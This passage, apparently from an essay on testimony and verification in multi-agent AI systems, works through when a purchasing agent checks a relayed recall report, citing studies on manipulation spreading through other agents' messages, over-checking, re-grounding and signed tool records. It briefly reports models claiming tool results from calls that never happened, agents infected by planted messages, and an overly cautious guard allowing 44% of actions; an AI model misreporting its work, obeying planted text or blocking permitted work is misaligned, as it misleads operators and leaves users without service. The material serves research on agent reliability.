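When it may be facing a manipulator, the purchasing agent can't simply assume sincerity, as Fricker would allow it to, and the usual tests mostly measure competence. If the rival has tampered with the report on only one batch out of 1,000, a random sample of 300 reports has a 70% chance of missing it.

A better test varies only who would benefit. The operator could give the search agent pairs of notices that are identical except for the manufacturer's name. An agent that is merely careless should make about as many mistakes with either name. The operator should also examine more of the reports that somebody has a motive to falsify, because a random sample is no more likely to include them than other reports.

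A report that goes against the reporter's interest is also good evidence. If the seller's agent tells the purchasing agent about a recall of the seller's own stock, it doesn't hide every recall. It might still admit to small recalls in order to be believed when it denies a large one, so the evidence is stronger when the admission harms the seller more.

Developers test whether models resist manipulation, but the results have become less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score about as high as the commonly used robustness tests allow. High scores on these older tests are therefore little help in judging which of two recent models is safer. OpenAI trained another model to search for weaknesses that the tests miss.

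A model that resists direct manipulation can also be manipulated through other agents. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a perfect score of 100 for resisting direct manipulation, but the same model scored 0.62 for infectiousness and 0.77 for obedience when malicious influence came through other robots' messages. A reductionist should therefore want tests in which the planted text reaches the agent from another agent, as it would in the recall chain.

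The warning that protected agents in *Mind Viruses* gives each side some support. An anti-reductionist can point out that the agents needed no record of their colleagues, only alertness to a particular danger. A reductionist can reply that somebody had to discover the danger before anyone could write the warning, and that a false batch number contains no cause to promote and no request to spread it. Infection rates can't show whether a warned agent has learned to recognize manipulation or has become harder to persuade of anything. To find out, an operator would have to send warned agents true recall notices along with the planted messages and count how many true notices they reject.

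## Deciding when to go back to the source

An operator can test agents for accuracy and honesty in advance, but the purchasing agent still has to decide what to do with the message it has received. It can accept the report, question the agent that sent it, ask another agent, or open the recall notice. Opening the notice is usually the most reliable option and the most work, and an agent that did so for every message would gain little from working with other agents.

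### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when

chance of error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of the check.

Suppose acting on a false report costs 1,000, and reading the notice costs 20 and catches 90% of errors. The check is worth making when the chance of error is above 20/(0.9 × 1,000), or 2.2%. The purchasing agent should open the notice whenever its confidence in the report is below 97.8%.

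If each relay has a 1% chance of reversing the answer and the agent started with an even prior, its confidence should be 99.0% after one relay, 98.0% after two and 97.1% after three. Checking the notice would save 18 on average after two relays, which is less than the check costs, and 26 after three, which is more. So the agent should accept the report after two relays and open the notice after three. If the notice confirms the report, the chance of error drops to about 0.3%, so a second reading would save less than 3.

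The two possible messages about batch 417 need separate calculations. In the original example, the prior chance of a recall is 10%, and each of three relays has a 5% chance of reversing the message. If the message is "not recalled", there is a 1.7% chance that the batch was recalled. If buying a faulty device costs 1,000, a check saves about 15 on average, which is less than the 20 it costs. If the message is "recalled", there is a 59% chance that the batch is fine. Even if delaying a good order costs only 100, a check saves about 53 on average. The agent should therefore check a "recalled" message and accept a "not recalled" one, although a mistake about "not recalled" would cost ten times as much. If a faulty device could cost 10,000, the agent should check both.

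The cheaper checks can find fewer of the mistakes. This example uses the earlier chain with 1% errors and assumes that a comparison catches 90% of the errors in the relays it covers. The coordinating agent can compare its message with the summary it received, which covers one relay. Another agent can compare the message with the search agent's stored report, which covers two. Only a comparison with the notice covers all three. The costs in the table are also assumptions.

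| Choice | Share of errors caught | Average saving | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the report | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Question the coordinating agent | 30% | 8.8 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Ask another agent to reread the search report | 60% | 17.6 | 15 | 2.6 |
| Read the notice | 90% | 26.5 | 20 | 6.5 |

Questioning the coordinating agent would be the best single choice if it cost 1 instead of 5 and the agent still had the summary. If the agent has discarded the summary, asking "Are you sure?" can only get a second opinion on the same sentence. A search agent that has kept the notice is a much better agent to question, because it can quote the line that lists the batch.

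### When to decline without checking

A check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to agents that rely on notes from earlier sessions. In one example, an agent has a sixty-day-old shipping address with a recorded confidence of 0.72. It should use the address for routine printed documents, but ship something valuable only after confirming the address. The note is identical in both cases, so the agent can't decide whether to check it using a score based on the note alone.

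Wang and colleagues also prove that as the harm from a mistake grows, the best decision can change from acting, to checking, to declining without a check. The last change happens because checks are rarely perfect. If a mistake would be harmful enough, even a reassuring result leaves too much risk, so the agent might as well skip the check.

We can apply their method to the "not recalled" message, where the chance of a recall is 1.7%. Suppose giving up the order costs 100, and the check costs 20 and is right 95% of the time.

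| Harm from buying a recalled device | Best decision |
|---|---|
| Below about 1,630 | Order |
| Between about 1,630 and 86,000 | Check first |
| Above about 86,000 | Don't order |

The simple rule puts the threshold for checking at about 1,230. That is too low here because the rule leaves out two costs: an agent that discovers a real recall still loses the order, and a check that is sometimes wrong will cancel some good orders.

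Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into a program, AMV-Guard, that reviews an agent's proposed actions before they take effect. They tested it on simulated tasks in which some of the agent's notes were out of date. AMV-Guard approved no harmful actions and had an average checking cost of 1.22. A policy of checking everything had a higher average cost, 1.98, and still approved some harmful actions. Some facts had no available check and some checks were unreliable, which probably explains why checking everything did not remove the need to decline some actions. AMV-Guard was also very cautious, allowing only 44% of proposed actions.

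### Whether models check the right things

Chu and Huang included 74 scenarios in which a model could pay to test one of two partners before they worked together. The test was worth its price in 42 of them. Claude Sonnet 5 bought the test in 29 of the other 32, and Gemini 3.8 Flash bought it in 26. Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped a worthwhile test in 8 of the 42. In one scenario, the test cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by only 0.046, but all seven models except GPT-5.6 Sol bought it.

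The agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues observed had the opposite fault and never checked another agent's factual claim against a source. Telling models to check more would help agents like these, but it would worsen the problem in models that already check too much. This is another reason to leave the calculation to ordinary software.

Models can also miss evidence that comes from ordinary work. In seven pairs of scenarios, a model could learn about a partner either by buying an audit or by dividing the work so that each partner's results were visible. Claude Sonnet 5 bought the audit all seven times, but when dividing the work provided the same information, it always chose the option with the lowest immediate cost. An operator could get some of this evidence with little effort by giving two search agents separate notices, so that a mistake can be traced to the agent that made it.

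Many systems check only when agents disagree, but *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Kurni, 2026) points out that a large majority may reflect a single mistake. Checking after a fixed number of relays is no better as a general policy. The third relay was the right time to check in the example only because of the assumed error rate and costs. With a 5% error rate and the same costs, the agent should check after the first relay.

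### Thinking harder or finding out more

Before paying for a check, the purchasing agent could simply think for longer about the message. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, distinguish this from obtaining new information. Let M be what the agent has received, W the result of an outside check, and V the lowest expected loss that an ideal reasoner could achieve with the information in brackets. Then

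V(M, W) ≤ V(M),

because an ideal reasoner could always ignore W. If W carries information about the answer that M lacks, the loss is strictly lower for at least some decisions. Rereading M can't lower V(M), however long the agent spends on it.

More thought can still help a real agent get closer to that limit. If the message gives the batch as "417 or 477" and also mentions that the manufacturer has made only 450 batches, an agent that thinks about this can rule out 477. But if the message is just "Batch 417 is under recall", more thought won't reveal that the search agent worked from a blurred scan. A second agent that criticizes the message has the same problem unless it knows something the first doesn't.

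Going back to a source gives an agent new information only if the agent doesn't already know what the source says. When Ao and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini four-option questions about fictional entities, it got 24.3% right without a lookup tool, about what it would get by guessing, and 82.7% with one. On general-knowledge questions it scored 90.7% alone and 87.2% with access to Wikipedia, probably because it already knew most of what it could find there. Checking the source is more likely to help with a recall notice published this morning, because the agent can't have learned about it in training.

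The fall from 90.7% to 22.5% that Zeng cites also comes from these experiments, where the task was answering multiple-choice questions, not planning. The two figures come from separate trials, not from the start and end of one chain. A single agent that could read each question scored 90.7%. In the relays, only the first agent saw the question, and it was told to analyse the question *without* answering. Relays of two agents scored 41.2%, relays of three 43.5% and relays of five 22.5%.

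Most of the damage therefore came at the first handoff, when the answering agent could no longer see the question, so the figures are a poor guide to how quickly a faithfully copied fact degrades. Better messages also helped. On a subset of 50 questions, relays of three agents scored 58.1% when they passed on prose and 75.2% when they passed on a probability for each option.

### Giving later agents the original problem

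If losing sight of the question does so much damage, it should help to give a later agent the original source or problem as well as the previous agent's message. This is called re-grounding. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, tested it on 120 mathematics problems with four open models.

Each problem went through four stages, which extracted the information, set up the calculation, computed the result and formatted the answer. The researchers inserted one error at the first stage, a false intermediate step with a wrong answer. They then gave the original problem to none, one, two or all three of the later stages, starting with the second.

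The table shows the share of accuracy each model retained, which is its accuracy with the error divided by its accuracy in the same arrangement without the error.

| Model | No re-grounding | One stage re-grounded | All three re-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8% | 76.2% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.9% | 70.5% | 71.1% |
| Phi-4 | 23.0% | 66.7% | 70.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.7% | 86.1% | 95.7% |

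Most of the benefit came from the first re-grounded stage. For Qwen3-14B, that stage added about 60 tokens to a process that used about 920. The model's score in the last column is lower only because re-grounding also raised its accuracy without the error, which is the baseline for the score. Its accuracy with the error rose from 20.8% to 53.3% with one stage re-grounded and to 60.0% with all three. Llama's retention looks high because the model solved only 20.0% of the problems even without the error, so it had little accuracy to lose.

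In another version, each stage received the full transcript of earlier outputs, including the error, but not the original problem. Qwen3-14B still solved only about a fifth of the problems, about as many as when it received just the previous message. Re-grounding it in the original problem, in addition to the transcript, again helped. For the recall report, sending the purchasing agent every message in the chain doesn't replace sending it the notice. The messages can show where an error entered, but only if one of them contains the right answer.

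Bu and colleagues also added an extra agent, an inspector, to review the work. An inspector that couldn't see the original problem changed none of Qwen3-14B's results, but one that could see it raised accuracy from 20.8% to 81.7%. When there was no error to find, an inspector that couldn't see the problem lowered Phi-4's accuracy by 19 points and Llama's by 13. An operator should add a reviewer to the recall chain only if the reviewer can see the notice.

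Even an agent that has the source may be swayed by a bad report. With all three stages re-grounded, Phi-4 solved 58.3% of the problems when the false message was present and 79.2% when an uninformative line replaced it. The Qwen models showed no clear difference. Even so, the Phi-4 result is another reason for the purchasing agent to read the notice and form its own view before it looks at the summary again.

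Even without an inserted error, a single call to the model clearly beat the staged process for three of the four models. For Qwen3-14B, the single call scored 83.3% and the staged process 56.7%. For Phi-4, the difference was too small to be sure of. Re-grounding in effect restores the access to the source that the single call always had. If the purchasing agent can read the notice itself at reasonable cost, the operator may not need the other three agents for this job.

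These were fairly small models, with extended reasoning switched off, working on problems that contained everything needed for the answer. The researchers always started re-grounding at the stage right after the error, so the experiment can't show whether re-grounding only the last stage would have worked as well.

### Where in the chain to check

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) gives a formula for a check at a single relay. If the relay is right with probability r and the check catches a share v of its errors, its reliability becomes

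1 − (1 − r)(1 − v).

If a relay is right 95% of the time, a check that catches 90% of its errors raises that to 99.5%. In a chain of twenty such relays, checking every one raises the chance that all are correct from 36% to 90%, while checking only one raises it to 38%.

Comparing the final message with the source does better than either. If that comparison also catches 90% of errors, the result is right about 94% of the time, with one check instead of twenty. Its main drawback is that it comes too late if an agent earlier in the chain has already acted on the report. A check is therefore most useful just before the first action that would be hard to undo.

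### What checking means for the two theories

For a reductionist, opening the notice gives the purchasing agent a better reason to believe that batch 417 is under recall, and it also adds a case to the search agent's track record.

That record will be misleading if the agent opens notices only when a report looks doubtful or an order is expensive, because those reports aren't typical. The operator should also check a small random sample to get the error rate used in the rule, even though the rule itself wouldn't justify checking each of those reports.

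An anti-reductionist can say that the purchasing agent was entitled to believe the report all along, and that checking before an expensive action is a separate requirement. The shipping address example supports this, because the agent can be equally confident of the address for both parcels and still have good reason to confirm it for only one.

But the checking rule requires an error rate, which Presumptive Right doesn't provide. The anti-reductionist could use the average error rate for similar agents, but that is the kind of evidence about speakers that reductionists required all along.

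On the transmission view, the purchasing agent can also gain knowledge from reading the notice that it didn't get from the chain. This can happen when, for example, the summarizing agent lost the report and guessed correctly.

### When the source is gone, secret or too costly to read

If the agent can't check the report, it must either act on it or decline to act. Suppose acting on a false report does 1,000 units of harm and declining does 100. The agent should decline once the chance that the report is false exceeds 10%. If the claim was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, and each relay has a 1% chance of reversing the report, the chance passes 10% at the twelfth relay.

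Models have to be able to decline to answer, though. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) gave models notes from earlier work that contained a mistake. In one problem, someone buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, and the earlier work wrongly put the pens at $27 and the total at $55. The models then received a correction that identified the mistake but did not supply the answer. When the note contained only the total, they had nothing to recalculate from, and four of the eight models repeated the wrong total, although they abstained when the note was empty.

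The OpenAI and Anthropic models abstained in both cases, but when they had to fill in a form with no way to abstain, they entered the wrong value 72% to 100% of the time. A recall form that offers only "recalled" and "not recalled" would put the purchasing agent in the same position, so the form should include "can't tell" or a way to refer the case to a person.

Kwon recommends that an agent with limited space keep the source and drop the conclusion. The prices and quantities take up little room, and a later agent can use them to recalculate the total. When a model wrote its own notes under this instruction, later models recovered the right answer 49% to 88% of the time. For the recall, the search agent could copy word for word the line that lists the affected batches. If the line is saved before the notice disappears from the web, it will still be available afterward.

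A source may also be secret. A hospital, for example, might have no right to see the manufacturer's internal defect log and have to rely on an agent that does. *PCM* (2026) proposes signed records for such cases. The agent's calls to its tools pass through a signing service that it can't control, and no agent holds a signing key. The recipient can then tell results the service recorded from results the agent only reported, which matters because models sometimes report the results of tool calls that never happened. As with signed credentials, the signature doesn't make the content correct. The hospital could also ask the manufacturer a narrow question, such as whether batch 417 is in the log. The answer would reveal much less than the log itself.

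When a source is expensive to read, several agents can share the cost. If one reading costs 20 and serves ten purchasing agents, each with its own order, each agent's share is 2. In the first example, checking would then be worthwhile whenever confidence was below 99.8%, up from 97.8%. An agent can also read only part of the source. Searching a sixty-page notice for "417" and reading the surrounding lines might catch only 60% of errors, but at a cost of 2 it would be worth doing whenever confidence was below 99.7%. The search could miss a condition on another page, such as the one about charger B.

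Human review is often the most expensive check. Ao and colleagues show that an agent should request it when the expected loss from the agent's own best decision is greater than the expected loss from review, including delay and the reviewer's mistakes. After the "recalled" message in the original example, the purchasing agent's best decision is to delay the order, which has an expected loss of about 59, so a review that costs 200 would not be worth it.
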